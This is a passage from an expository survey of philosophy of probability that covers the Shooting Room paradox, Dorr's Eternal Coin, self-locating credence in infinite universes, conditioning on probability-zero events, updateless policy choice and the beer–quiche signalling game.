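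Suppose, for example, q_n is 1/2^n. George then enters with probability 36/37 and dies with probability 1/37. If Tracy learns that the game lasted exactly n rounds, her credence that he died becomes 1/(2^n − 1). After a game of seven rounds, a million people have entered and 900,000 have died, but she thinks the chance that George died is only 1/127, because her prior makes her confident that he had an early number. Every countably additive prior has some bias of this kind, because q_n must tend to zero.

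### A uniform prior over draft numbers

Bartha and Hitchcock find this bias troubling, since neither George nor Tracy knows anything about how people got their numbers. They first consider a game capped at M rounds. If no double six has come up by then, the executioner frees the last group. This game needs only a finite population, so George can give every draft number the same credence.

His credence that he enters a game is then proportional to its number of players. Compare the games that reach the cap safely with those that end in a double six:

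- A double six in round M is 1/35 as likely as a safe game, and both have the same number of players.
- A double six one round earlier is 36/35 times as likely as one in round M, but the game has a tenth of the players. Its weight is therefore 36/350 of the previous weight, and the same factor applies for each step further back.

Relative to the safe games, the games that end in a double six have a total weight of

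1/35 × (1 + 36/350 + (36/350)² + …) = 5/157.

So once George learns that he is a player, his credence that the game ends in a double six is about 5/162, or 0.031. The sum is slightly shorter in a capped game, but this barely changes the result unless the cap is very low. Before George learns that he is a player, the probability of a double six is 0.18 with a cap of seven rounds, 0.94 with a cap of 100, and within a trillionth of 1 with a cap of 1,000. In each case, it falls to about 0.031 once he learns this.

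If the game ended in a double six, George's credence in having died should be 0.9, apart from a tiny correction for games of one round. This matches the 1/36 chance of rolling a double six, since 5/162 × 0.9 = 1/36, so George and Tracy are both right in the capped game.

Bartha and Hitchcock remove the cap with non-standard analysis, which adds infinitesimals and infinitely large whole numbers to the ordinary numbers and keeps the usual rules of arithmetic. If M and the population m are both infinitely large, each draft number can have the infinitesimal probability 1/m. The same calculation then gives results that differ from 5/162 and 0.9 by at most an infinitesimal.

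This game still allows infinite draft numbers and infinitely late rounds. When Bartha and Hitchcock return to the original game, with only ordinary draft numbers and rounds, two events become non-measurable, so their probability is undefined under the non-standard prior. These are "George enters", meaning in some finite round, and "the game ends", meaning after finitely many rounds. The prior covers only sets that behave like finite ones in its arithmetic, and the set of all ordinary whole numbers isn't one of these.

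An intermediate game keeps the infinitely large population but has only ordinary rounds. For this game, Peter Loeb's construction turns the non-standard prior into a countably additive, real-valued one, which gives "George enters" probability zero and "the game ends" probability one. The ratio formula doesn't define probabilities conditional on "George enters" in either game.

Bartha and Hitchcock therefore replace this event with a slightly larger one, that George enters a game with an infinitely large cap. This has a positive, infinitesimal probability, so they can calculate the ratios. The answers are the same for every such cap, apart from infinitesimal differences, as long as the population is large enough. They use these answers as the probabilities given that George enters:

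| Event | Probability given that George enters |
|---|---|
| The game ends | 5/162 |
| George dies | 1/36 |
| George dies, if the game also ends | 0.9 |

These probabilities are real numbers, but they are only finitely additive. Given that George enters, each particular finite length has probability zero, but the probability that the game has some finite length is 5/162.

Tracy is certain that the game will end, but learning that George has entered lowers her credence in this to 5/162. This couldn't happen if "George enters" had positive probability, because the ratio formula never lowers a credence of one. When she then hears that the game has ended, the news is surprising and raises her credence in George's death from 1/36 to 0.9. Bartha and Hitchcock consider it an advantage of their method that an agent can give up a certainty in this way.

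However, the answer of 0.9 depends on how they approximate the uniform prior. Suppose that George is certain his number is among the first million, gives each of these numbers equal credence, and plays the game without a cap. This prior is countably additive, so the earlier proof applies. His credence in dying is 1/36, even if he learns that the game has ended. The same is true for any number larger than a million, so the answer in the limit is 1/36 instead of 0.9.

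Both methods make George's credences more and more even, but they treat long games differently. With the million numbers and a cap of seven rounds, a game without a double six by round seven counts as never ending. Without the cap, the same game ends later, after George has left the room alive. As with the strips around the Greenwich circle, the prior doesn't determine which limit to take.

### Objections to both priors

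McCutcheon (2018), in *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, appeals to Reflection, the principle that a person's current credence should equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. He considers a version by William Eckhardt in which players bet money that the roll won't be a double six. In McCutcheon's telling, all the players meet after the game to hear the results. He reads Eckhardt as saying that a player's credence in losing should be 1/36 before the roll and about 0.9 at the meeting. The game is certain to end, so the player can predict this rise. A bookie could sell the player a ticket on winning for 0.97 before the roll and buy it back for 0.10 at the meeting.

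A countably additive prior over draft numbers satisfies Reflection, because the player's expected credence in losing at the meeting is exactly 1/36. McCutcheon objects that such a prior allows a group Dutch book, a set of bets that each member of a group finds fair but that together cost the group money. People with the same evidence should presumably have the same prior. Suppose they all give credence 1/2 to having draft number 1. A bookie offers 100 of them a bet that pays 0.50 if they have that number and costs 0.50 otherwise. At most one of them can win, so the group loses at least 49. A similar bet works against any countably additive prior they share, because the prior must give some round positive credence, and only finitely many people can be in that round.

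This objection is strongest against the view that observers with the same evidence must have the same credences. Someone who follows *Against Self-Location* in denying that reason requires any particular division can let different people have different priors, or accept that some groups will bet badly. Each member of such a group still has a coherent prior, and nobody can make a Dutch book against George alone.

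Under the non-standard prior, George's probability of dying doesn't predictably rise from 1/36 to 0.9, because after entering he no longer expects the game to end. McCutcheon objects that this prior gives the wrong probability for the next roll. Given fair dice, the probability that George survives and the following group dies is 35/36 × 1/36, or about 0.027. The non-standard method instead gives the game a 5/162 probability of ending, in which case 9% of the players are in the second-to-last group, so the result is 5/162 × 0.09 = 1/360, or about 0.003. The method therefore implies that if George survives, he should think the next roll has only a 1/350 probability of being a double six, although he knows that the dice are fair.

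The capped game explains this number. A survivor of that game was in the last permitted round with probability about 0.9, and nobody rolls the dice after that round, so the low figure is correct there. Without a cap, another roll follows every group that survives, so the method gives George a credence that conflicts with a chance he knows. Bartha and Hitchcock rely on the chances of the dice to support 1/36 for George's own roll, so they can't easily ignore the chances for the next roll.

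McCutcheon traces the puzzle to the infinite expected number of players. Each round after the second has ten times as many people as the one before and is 35/36 as likely to take place, so it adds about 9.7 times as much to the expected number as the previous round. With these group sizes, the expectation is finite only if the game has less than a 1/10 chance of continuing after each round.

He compares the Shooting Room with a "Brutal Room", in which players win only on a double six and the game continues only if they win. The expected number of players is then 35/26. To avoid a uniform prior over an infinite population, he supposes that people play the game infinitely often and that everyone takes part exactly once. A player can then have credence 26/35 in being in the first round, with countably additive credences for the later rounds. At the meeting, the player has a 13/18 chance of being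 alone, which means they lost. If others are present, 10% of the group have won. The expected credence in winning is therefore 5/18 × 1/10 = 1/36, which is the probability of rolling a double six.

In the Shooting Room, the same method would give a credence of one divided by infinity in being in the first round. McCutcheon thinks there is little hope of a solution that takes the set-up at face value. But the conflict requires both an infinite expected number of players and a prior that treats all the potential players alike. A countably additive prior over draft numbers gives George 1/36 in the same game, even though the expected number of players is still infinite.

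### Very large and infinite universes

Self-sampling and self-indication don't need draft numbers, because they divide credence only among observers who exist. Suppose the laboratory makes new copies for each round instead of calling people from an infinite population. Every game that ends has finitely many copies, so self-sampling can divide that game's probability equally among them. A copy's credence that it is in the fatal round is then 1/36 × 1 + 35/36 × 0.9, or about 0.903, even before the dice are rolled. This is a definite answer from a countably additive prior, but it conflicts with the known chance of 1/36.

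Self-indication multiplies each game's probability by its number of copies. The resulting weight grows by a factor of about 9.7 with each additional round, so the total is infinite and the weights can't be rescaled to sum to 1. Isaacs and colleagues' ur-prior for self-indication requires a single upper limit on the number of observers in any world, while their ur-prior for self-sampling requires only that each world have finitely many.

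They also show how ordinary evidence can favour enormous universes. Suppose there is either a single universe or a collection of 10^100 universes, and the collection has a prior probability of one in a million. Someone reads a 410-page book of random-looking text. It is extremely unlikely that anyone would read that exact book, but it is nearly 10^100 times as likely in the collection as in the single universe. If the evidence is only that somebody reads it, the probability of the collection rises to almost 1. A detailed history of the Napoleonic wars would have much the same effect.

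Compartmentalized conditionalization leads to this result. Self-indication also strongly favours the collection, because the collection is expected to contain more readers of the book. Self-sampling can avoid the result, since the expected proportion of observers who read the book need not be higher in the collection. But if a world contains infinitely many observers, none of the three rules, as Isaacs and colleagues state them, gives a prior. They call finding a suitable rule, known in cosmology as the measure problem, an important open question.

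Cosmologists usually count observers within a finite region and see what happens to the proportions as the region grows. The result can depend on how the region grows, just as the share of even numbers depended on the order of the list. *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?* (2012) shows that, in a toy model, no measure satisfies both of two simple axioms. Arntzenius and Dorr are more optimistic in *Self-Locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2016), where they develop a Bayesian framework for hypotheses with infinite populations that makes sense of the cosmologists' practice.

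Pruss thinks the problem also affects everyday predictions. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people with your memories may roll a die, and infinitely many will get a one while infinitely many will not. If your credence depends on the proportion who get a one, you need a measure before you can predict your own roll. He concludes that scientific arguments for such a universe undermine themselves, because they rely on probabilities that would be undefined in it.

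One reply is that the die's chance supports a credence of 1/6, so you don't need to count the other people. George can defend 1/36 in the same way. This reply doesn't help a copy in the endless laboratory that wants to know whether its number is even, because no chance process gave it that number.

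## The Eternal Coin: self-locating belief conditional on a probability-zero event

Dorr's *The Eternal Coin* (2010) describes a case in which relying on a known chance gives a different answer from treating positions equally.

A fair coin has been tossed every day through an infinite past and will be tossed every day forever. You have no contact with the coin and never get any evidence about how it lands. How confident should you be that it lands heads today, given that it lands heads on every future day? How confident should you be, given that it landed heads on every past day?

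Both conditions are null events, because a run of n heads has probability 1/2^n, which tends to zero as n grows. They are also self-locating, because someone who knew the whole sequence of results could still be unsure which toss is today's. The Eternal Coin therefore raises puzzles both about extending a prior to null conditions and about extending a prior about the world to centred worlds. Arntzenius and Dorr note that these two kinds of puzzle are much alike.

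If you really learnt that the coin had always landed heads, you should conclude that it isn't fair. Dorr therefore asks only about your credences on the supposition that the whole description is true, including that the coin is fair.

### The Principal Principle and the answer 1/2

The obvious answer to both questions is 1/2. The argument for it uses David Lewis's 1980 Principal Principle, under which, if the chance of an event is x, your credence in it should be x, provided that the rest of your evidence is admissible. Evidence is admissible if it affects your credence in an outcome only through your credence about the outcome's chance. Thomas points out in *Doomsday and objective chance* that someone who has already seen a coin land tails should no longer have credence 1/2 in heads.

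Myrvold shows that the principle can be applied without conditioning on null events, even though each exact value of an unknown chance can have credence zero. It is enough to condition on the chance lying in an interval to which you give positive credence. Your conditional credence in the outcome must then lie in that interval too.

The tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the chance of heads today is 1/2 given any consistent hypothesis about the other days. You have no other relevant evidence, so by the Principal Principle your credence in heads today should be 1/2, even if you suppose that the coin lands heads on all the other days.

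Kolmogorov's theory allows this answer but doesn't require it. The possible pasts form a partition, and a rule that gives heads today probability 1/2 after every past satisfies the averaging condition. It is also the only continuous version, if two pasts count as close when they agree over a long stretch of recent days. But the all-heads past has probability zero, so, as Myrvold says, Dorr can give heads today probability 1 after that past without changing the probability of anything the coin might do.

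### Indifference about which day it is

One of Dorr's arguments for the answer 1 uses a relative of Elga's indifference principle. Under this principle, if several hypotheses differ only about what day it is, and your evidence doesn't favour any of them, you should consider them equally likely given that one of them is true. Halfers and thirders both reason this way about Beauty's Monday and Tuesday.

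Now suppose that the coin lands heads on every future day. If it never lands tails, it lands heads today. Otherwise there is a last day of tails, followed by an endless run of heads. Call the last day of tails day 0, and number the days after it 1, 2, 3 and so on. Today must be day 0 or later, and the coin lands tails today only if today is day 0.

Given that today is one of the days from 0 to n, indifference gives each of them credence 1/(n + 1). Adding more days to the list can only lower your credence that today is day 0. So given that today is one of the numbered days, your credence in day 0 is at most 1/(n + 1) for every n, so it must be zero. Your credence in heads today is therefore 1. The same argument with time reversed covers the all-heads past.

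The answer 1/2 requires very unequal credences across these days. Day 0 gets 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/4 to day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. You would be 99.9% sure that today is one of the first ten numbered days, although infinitely many come after them. But the indifference argument gives up countable additivity, as George's uniform prior did in the Shooting Room.

Anyone who agrees with *Against Self-Location* that reason doesn't require indifference can accept the unequal credences. Dorr says that indifference principles have "a well-deserved bad name", and that if the argument from indifference were the only one for a conditional credence of 1, it would be legitimate to side with the Principal Principle. His other argument does not assume indifference.

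### Updating, Constancy and Positivity

Let Past be the claim that the coin landed heads on every past day, and Future the claim that it will land heads on every future day. Past+ and Future+ add that it lands heads today. Dorr has three premises:

- *Updating.* You don't change your mind about the coin overnight, although the day you now call "today" becomes "yesterday". What you call Future today, you will call Future+ tomorrow, and what you call Past+ today, you will call Past. So tomorrow's credence in Future+, given Past or Future+, should equal today's credence in Future, given Past+ or Future.
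- *Constancy.* Your evidence doesn't change in any relevant way overnight. So tomorrow's credence in Future+, given Past or Future+, should equal today's credence in Future+ given the same condition.
- *Positivity.* Given that Past or Future is true, you give both of them positive credence.

The first two premises also apply to your credences in Past and Past+. Together they imply that

Cr(Future+ given Past or Future+) = Cr(Future given Past+ or Future), and

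Cr(Past given Past or Future+) = Cr(Past+ given Past+ or Future).

Call the first number a and the second b. Now suppose that Past or Future is true. On that supposition, let u be your credence in "Past or Future+", and v your credence in "Past+ or Future". By the multiplication rule for primitive conditional probabilities, your credences on the same supposition are

Future+: a × u, Future: a × v, Past: b × u, Past+: b × v.

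Positivity makes the credences in Future and Past positive, so you can divide by them:

Cr(heads today given Future) = au/av = u/v,

Cr(heads today given Past) = bv/bu = v/u.

Each answer is the reciprocal of the other. Since neither can be greater than 1, both must equal 1.

Dorr (2008), in *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, derived an early version of this result from a single rule. After adjusting for the change of date, your credence tomorrow in a claim, conditional on today's evidence, should equal your credence today in that claim, conditional on tomorrow's evidence. The same handout describes a case in which different symmetries conflict. Every third house along an infinite road is red, and the occupants move each night so that everyone spends every second day in a red house. Treating successive days alike gives you credence 1/2 that your house is red, while treating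 neighbouring houses alike gives 1/3. The coin argument uses only shifts from one day to the next within one person's life.

The argument also works only for patterns that some shift leaves unchanged. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails is unchanged by a shift of two days, so a similar argument applies to it. Any shift turns an irregular sequence into a different one, so Updating and Constancy don't conflict with independence in that case. Dorr thinks you should be certain that the coin's actual results are of a kind for which the answer is 1/2.

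Dorr faces a different indeterminacy with irregular sequences. Given that either the coin's past or its future matches a particular irregular sequence, it is unclear how likely it is that the future does. If today's result is independent of the others, shifting the sequence by one day changes the odds by a factor of four, and Dorr knows of no principle that determines at which shift the odds should be even.

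### The cost of denying a premise

Myrvold constructs conditional probabilities on which heads today still has probability 1/2 given Future. He applies the ratio formula to only the tosses from n days ago to n days ahead, then lets n grow. Given Past or Future, the two are equally likely. But given Past or Future+, the probability of Future+ is only 1/3, because it requires one more head than Past. Given Past+ or Future, the probability of Future is 2/3. Updating and Constancy together require these last two probabilities to be equal.

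Either Updating or Constancy fails, depending on whether you move this window of days tomorrow. If you leave it centred on today's date, you keep the same opinions about each particular day, so Updating holds. But the window will contain n + 1 past days and n − 1 future days, so the ratio of your credence in Future+ to your credence in Past will rise from 1/2 to 2, and Constancy fails. If you recentre the window on tomorrow's date, the ratio stays at 1/2 and Updating fails.

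Dorr shows that anyone who gives up only Constancy must multiply this ratio by four every day, which increases it about a millionfold in ten days. Since no evidence about the coin arrives, you would have to work out each day's ratio from your memory of earlier ones. Suppose you wake each morning without memories of your past and recover them at noon. This morning your ratio was 1, and at noon you remember that yesterday afternoon it was 8. Dorr doubts that you could be obliged to raise today's ratio to 32, because your earlier opinion wasn't based on any information about the coin.

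If you give up Updating instead, you can foresee your own mistakes. Suppose your ratio is 1 every day. On 1 October, given that 11 October either comes after an unbroken past of heads or begins an endless run of heads, you are almost certain that it begins an endless run, at odds of about a million to one. On 21 October, using the same method and no new evidence, you will be equally certain that it comes after an unbroken past of heads. So on 1 October you can predict that, if either hypothesis is true, you will almost certainly be wrong on 21 October. Dorr thinks no rational person could accept this, although he doesn't derive this verdict from Reflection, which he thinks has decisive counterexamples.

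Giving up Positivity means treating either Past or Future as infinitely more likely than the other. Dorr compares this to an infinite row of houses with a coin tossed in each, where it would be crazy to think heads in every house to the east infinitely more likely than heads in every house to the west. The bias also wouldn't be enough to protect the answer 1/2. If Past were infinitely more likely than Future, you could combine Past with an unrelated, extremely improbable event so that the combination was about as likely as Future, then run the argument again.

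Myrvold agrees that it would be bizarre to treat today and tomorrow differently if the coin really were eternal. He finds an answer of 1 no better, because today's toss is independent of the last n tosses for every n. If the Eternal Coin is only an idealization of a long finite series, he sees no need for shift symmetry, since the finite series doesn't have it. For a truly eternal coin, he would keep both symmetries by leaving credences conditional on probability-zero events undefined.

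Dorr objects that this would be an overreaction. He says we need chances conditional on null events to explain how the chances at one time lead to those at a later time, since the history in between may have had chance zero. But a regular conditional distribution over complete histories can explain this. Myrvold argues that two such distributions that differ only on a null set of histories are formulations of the same theory. Leaving credences given Past or Future undefined therefore seems less of a problem than Dorr suggests, especially since the agent in his puzzle never learns either one.

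### Sets of probability functions

A milder response leaves only some of these credences undefined. You might have credence 1/2 in heads today given Future, but no definite opinion about how likely Past is compared with Future+. Imprecise credence models this formally by representing your beliefs with a set of probability functions. If every function in the set gives A the same probability given B, that probability is your credence in A given B; otherwise you have no single credence.

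Myrvold's windows can supply such a set, with one function for each day in history and each function's window centred on its day. All of the functions give heads today probability 1/2 given Past or given Future. The ratio of Future+ to Past is 1/2 in the function centred on today, 2 in the one centred on yesterday, 8 in the one centred on the day before that, and 1/8 in the one centred on tomorrow. Overnight every ratio grows by a factor of four, but the set of ratios stays the same. The set as a whole therefore satisfies versions of Updating, Constancy and Positivity, although no single function satisfies both Updating and Constancy.

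Dorr shows that any set that does this while keeping the answer 1/2 must contain arbitrarily large ratios and ratios arbitrarily close to zero. You would then have no view on whether Past was a million times as likely as Future+ or a millionth as likely.

Dorr's main complaint is about imprecise credence in general. He accepts Elga's argument that an agent with a set of credence functions can behave reasonably over time only by choosing, in effect, one function to act on. He sees no good account of how this agent differs from one that had only that function all along. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, discusses a separate difficulty raised by the work of Gong and Meng, who find that imprecise probabilities help explain the classic paradoxes of conditional probability, but that the notion of updating itself becomes problematic.

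The set also leaves the argument from indifference unanswered. Every function in it still assigns the numbered days exactly 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so someone who uses it must explain why unequal credences are reasonable here when equal ones seem right for Beauty's Monday and Tuesday.

### The coin and the gong

Dorr adds a gong that rings only once in all of history and is equally likely to ring on any day. The probability of heads on the day of the gong, given heads on every later day, depends on whether one starts by considering the gong or the coin.

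We can first fix the day on which the gong rings. The coin's tosses are independent of the gong and of one another, so the chance of heads on that day is 1/2, even given heads on every later day.

Suppose we fix the coin's whole history first, and it ends in an infinite run of heads. The condition then holds if the gong rings on the last day of tails or on any day of the run. These infinitely many days are equally likely, so the chance that the gong rings on the day of tails is 0, and the chance of heads on the day it rings is 1.

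A long but finite calendar shows how the two answers arise. If the m tosses after the gong all land heads, the probability of heads on the day of the gong is 1/2, however large m is. If instead the calendar ends with a run of at least m heads, and the gong rings during this run or on the day just before it, this probability is 1 − 1/(m + 2), which is 0.99 when m is 98 and tends to 1 as m grows. In the infinite case, both conditions become "heads on every day after the gong", just as the two kinds of strip shrink to the Greenwich circle.

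Each order of conditioning corresponds to a partition, one by the day of the gong and the other by the coin's history. The Greenwich circle was a cell of both partitions of the globe, but here the condition cuts across the cells. To reach an answer, one has to reason that if the probability is the same within every cell, it is also the same overall.

That step can fail when the condition has probability zero. Dorr, Hawthorne and Isaacs, in *Solving a Paradox of Evidential Equivalence*, give an example with infinitely many fair coins, numbered from zero, exactly one of which lands heads. If we sort the coins into groups of three, each with two odd numbers and one even, then whichever group contains the coin that landed heads, the probability that this coin's number is odd should be 2/3. But if we sort the same coins into groups with one odd number and two even, the probability should be 1/3.

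A defender of partition-relativity could say that 1/2 and 1 are both correct answers about the gong, each relative to its own partition. Dorr instead thinks "coin first" and "gong first" describe two coherent ways for the chances to be, so there is a fact about which of them, if either, is true. If you have just heard the gong, your credence in heads today given Future should depend on how likely you think each is.

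Hearing the gong also makes Constancy fail, because tomorrow you will remember a gong from yesterday instead of one from a moment ago. Any other detail you think might be unique to today can have the same effect. Dorr therefore also assumes that your part of the universe repeats exactly every day, though the coin does not. Someone might object that you then lose evidence every night, so Updating no longer applies. Dorr replies that the details you forget have nothing to do with the coin. Even so, the answer 1 now depends on a much stranger set-up than an eternal coin.

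### Where the Principal Principle applies

Anyone who accepts the answer 1 has to explain why the Principal Principle gives the wrong result. Dorr tentatively suggests that the principle applies only to some ways of thinking about an event. In an example he borrows from John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, "Lucky" names whoever will win a fair lottery. You can be sure that Lucky will win, even though that person's chance of winning is tiny. The principle might also not apply when you think of a day as "today".

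But the exception could cover almost everything, because people think of nearly all particular things and times partly by their relation to themselves. Dorr considers restricting the principle to qualitative propositions, which describe the pattern of events without singling out any particular day or object. But scientists nearly always talk about the chances of particular things happening at particular times, and he admits that such claims would be hard to recover. Thomas gives a version of the principle with exceptions for people who don't know who they are, and applies it to Sleeping Beauty and the Doomsday argument.

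Giving up indifference doesn't guarantee agreement with chance either, even when no null events are involved. Dogramaci and colleagues describe someone who lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night, after which a fair coin decides who exists on Tuesday. Tails produces another person in a green room, and heads produces a person deceived by green light in a white room. If the deceived person gets a discount factor of 0.1, and heads and tails are equally likely given that it is Monday, then heads gets 1.1 shares out of 3.1, or about 0.35, rather than the coin's chance of 0.5.

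Dorr and colleagues later defended the restriction to qualitative propositions in response to a puzzle by Builes. Infinitely many people toss fair coins, only finitely many coins land heads, and the puzzle is how likely it is that yours did. Suppose that yours is the only nickel and all the others are quarters. Each quarter has a green heads side and a blue tails side, and the nickel has the colours reversed. Nothing favours heads over green, and finitely many quarters land green exactly when finitely many land heads, so the nickel should be as likely to land green as heads. Since the nickel's green side is tails, both probabilities are 1/2. But if you can identify your coin only as "mine", indifference gives the answer 0, because the proportion of coins that landed heads is zero.

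The order of events matters in this puzzle too. Suppose all the coins start as quarters, and a demon turns one into a nickel at random. If the demon chooses after the tosses, it has zero chance of picking one of the finitely many coins that landed heads, so your credence that the nickel landed heads should be 0. If it chooses before the tosses, your credence should be 1/2. If everything happens at once, the description doesn't determine what your credence should be, as with the coin and the gong.

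McCutcheon's *An Eternal Con* (2019) criticizes Dorr's arguments and part of Myrvold's reply. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) challenges the independence assumption behind the answer 1/2, arguing that if every proposition about infinitely many coin flips has a chance, the flips can't be both perfectly fair and perfectly independent. Standard probability theory avoids this result by leaving some sets of outcomes without a probability.

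Dorr and colleagues are open to saying that the credences in Builes's puzzle are not well defined. They know of no general principle that would require you to have these credences, except one that requires you to have credences conditional on every consistent proposition you can entertain.

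## When beliefs given probability-zero events change what an agent does

Dorr's agent never learns how the Eternal Coin landed, so it never has to act on its credences given that the coin always lands heads. Ann and Bob, who observe the horizontal coordinate X of a random point in the unit square, may have to act on theirs. Suppose that after the observation each can pay 0.2 for a ticket that pays 1 if the point lies below the diagonal. Ann gives this event probability x when X = x, so she buys whenever X is above 0.2. Bob does the same except at X = 0.3, where his version makes him certain that Y is 0.9, so he refuses. Before the observation, both policies have an expected profit of

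∫ (x − 0.2) dx, taken from 0.2 to 1, = 0.32.

According to Ann's beliefs, Bob gives up an expected 0.1 if X is exactly 0.3. But that observation has probability zero, so it doesn't affect the integral.

### Equal expected utility across versions

A policy assigns an act a(x) to each possible observation x. Let U(a, s) be the utility of act a in state s. One way to evaluate the policy is to average the utility over each posterior, then average the results over the observations:

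∫ [ ∫ U(a(x), s) dP(s given x) ] dP(x).

Two versions of the conditional distribution give the same posterior after almost every observation, so the expected utilities given each observation differ only on a null set, and their average over observations is the same. By the averaging condition, this average equals the expected utility under the joint prior, ∫ U(a(x), s) dP, which contains no conditional probabilities.

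Now suppose that Ann and Bob each use their own version to choose the best act after every observation. Each policy is then at least as good as the other according to the version used to choose it. Both versions give any policy the same expected utility, so the two policies are equally good.

Stinchcombe (2007), in *Homework #3, Micro, Spring 2007*, sets the finite case as an exercise. An agent will receive one of three signals, with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and zero. The best acts after the first two signals each have an expected utility of 6, so a policy that chooses them has an expected utility of 6 whatever the agent plans to do after the third. One act yields 5, 4 or 3 depending on the state, and another always yields 6, but planning to take the worse act after the third signal doesn't lower the policy's expected utility.

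So maximizing expected utility under the prior allows an agent to respond to a probability-zero signal even with an act that is not best under any posterior. Stinchcombe therefore also requires the act after such a signal to be best under some belief. One could further require that belief to be a limit of posteriors from nearby priors that give every signal positive probability. For a single agent, this further requirement excludes no additional acts, because every belief is such a limit.

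Mistakes about the partition can be more expensive, since an agent can make them at every observation. Suppose an agent will learn which meridian circle contains a random point on the globe, and can then pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the point is within 30° of the equator. An agent that gives this probability 1/2 on every meridian circle always buys, for an expected gain of 0.1. One that uses 1/3 on every circle never buys and forgoes that gain. Using 1/3 only on the Greenwich circle would not reduce the agent's expected gain, because the point has probability zero of being on that circle.

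### What the result assumes

The prior must be countably additive. Suppose a copy has a uniform prior over all the positive integers, and someone offers it a free dollar after it reads its number. Planning to refuse at any single number, such as 7, costs nothing in expectation, but planning to refuse at every number costs a dollar.

Utilities must also be integrable, which means their absolute values have a finite average. Suppose an agent observes a stake and then wins or loses that amount on a fair coin toss. After every observation, the bet has an expected value of zero. But if the average stake is infinite, the expected value of the whole policy is an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which is undefined.

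The comparison also has to use the same prior throughout. For someone who knows that the sensor for X has a 10% chance of being stuck at 0.3, Bob's refusal has an expected cost of 0.03, because the ticket is worth 0.5 and costs 0.2 when the sensor is stuck.

Finally, the policy must not affect which observations have probability zero. A plan for what to do after reading a thermometer doesn't change the temperature. But if other people respond to an agent's policy, the policy can determine what the agent will observe.

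### Choosing the whole policy in advance

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes updateless decision theory, which recommends following whatever policy the agent's earlier self would have committed to. In the survey's example, Alice draws a high or a low card and can show it to an opponent, who then gives an honest probability that it is high. She loses nothing if the opponent says 0, 25 cents if the opponent says 1/2, and a dollar if the opponent says 1.

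Once Alice has drawn a low card, her best move is to show it. But if she always shows low cards, her opponent will know that a hidden card is high, and her average loss will be 50 cents. If she never shows a card, she always loses 25 cents. An updateless agent chooses in advance never to show a card, and keeps to that policy even when it draws a low one.

Such an agent evaluates policies with its prior, so it never has to choose a version of the conditional probability. After observing X = 0.3, it does what it planned. It still needs a way to choose between policies that are equally good under the prior, some of which prescribe foolish acts after probability-zero observations. *Embedded Agency* raises a different limitation, that the earlier self must foresee every possible situation, which a realistic agent can't do.

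Policy choice also works in games of imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets what it knew or did. Suppose Sleeping Beauty sees a random number between 0 and 1 at each awakening and can then pay 0.4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Her policy is a set of numbers at which to buy, with total length L. On heads she makes L purchases on average and gains 0.6 from each. On tails she makes 2L and loses 0.4 on each. Her expected profit is therefore

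1/2 × 0.6L − 1/2 × 0.8L = −0.1L.

She should plan to refuse, and changing the plan at a null set of numbers makes no difference. The calculation uses the chance of heads but no credence about which day it is, so halfers and thirders can agree on the plan. They may disagree about carrying it out, because after waking, a halfer who considers only the present purchase will expect to gain 0.1 from it.

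### A breakfast nobody was expected to choose

The beer–quiche game in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) is a standard example of how a policy affects which observations have probability zero. A sender is wimpy with probability 0.1 and surly with probability 0.9, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. A receiver sees the breakfast but not the sender's type, and decides whether to fight.

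Ray (2006), in *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium*, gives payoffs for the game. The sender gets 1 for a favourite breakfast, which is quiche for the wimpy type and beer for the surly type, and 2 more for avoiding a fight:

| Sender's type | Quiche, fight | Quiche, no fight | Beer, fight | Beer, no fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimpy | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Surly | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The receiver gets 1 for fighting a wimpy sender or leaving a surly one alone, and otherwise gets nothing.

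In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed. Suppose that both types choose quiche. The receiver then learns nothing from the breakfast, remains 90% confident that the sender is surly, and doesn't fight. The surly type gets 2 but would prefer beer without a fight. If the receiver would fight with probability q after seeing beer, the surly type can expect

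q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q

from switching. This is no better than 2 if q is at least 1/2. But the receiver is willing to fight only after giving the wimpy type a probability of at least 1/2. Whether both types stay with quiche therefore depends on what the receiver would believe after seeing beer, which has probability zero as long as they do.

In another equilibrium, both types choose beer. The wimpy type gets 2, and would get 3 − 2q by switching to quiche, where q is now the probability of a fight after quiche. So this equilibrium also requires the receiver to be at least 50% confident, after an unexpected quiche, that the sender is wimpy. The sender's average payoff is 2.9 in the beer equilibrium and 2.1 in the quiche equilibrium, and the receiver's is 0.9 in both.

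While both types choose quiche, the receiver's plan to fight after beer doesn't lower the receiver's expected payoff, as the result about versions implies. But the plan keeps the surly type from choosing beer. If the receiver planned not to fight after beer, the surly type would switch to beer, which would then have probability 0.9 instead of zero.

### Beliefs as limits of small mistakes

The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed in 1982 that beliefs after unexpected acts should be limits of ordinary posteriors. To find these limits, one gives every act a small positive probability, so that the ratio formula applies everywhere, and then lets these probabilities shrink. In a sequential equilibrium, every player's strategy is best at every point in the game given such beliefs.

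In the quiche equilibrium, suppose the wimpy type chooses beer by mistake with probability w and the surly type does so with probability v. After seeing beer, the receiver should give the wimpy type probability

0.1w / (0.1w + 0.9v).

If the types are equally prone to mistakes, this is 0.1 however rare the mistakes are, and the equilibrium fails. If the wimpy type is nine times as prone, it is 1/2, which is just enough to sustain the equilibrium. The limit depends on the ratio of w to v, which can take any value as both shrink. Sequential equilibrium therefore allows any belief after beer. The strips around the Greenwich circle likewise had different limits depending on how their width varied.

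Cho and Kreps narrow the receiver's beliefs by considering which type of sender could gain from an unexpected choice. Ray explains their "intuitive criterion" with the quiche equilibrium, where the wimpy type gets 3 and could get at most 2 by switching to beer, while the surly type might gain. The receiver should therefore infer that anyone who orders beer is surly, and should not fight. The surly type would then switch to beer, so the equilibrium fails. In the beer equilibrium, the same reasoning implies that anyone who orders quiche is wimpy, so the receiver would still fight them and the equilibrium survives. The criterion assumes that the sender chose the unexpected breakfast deliberately.

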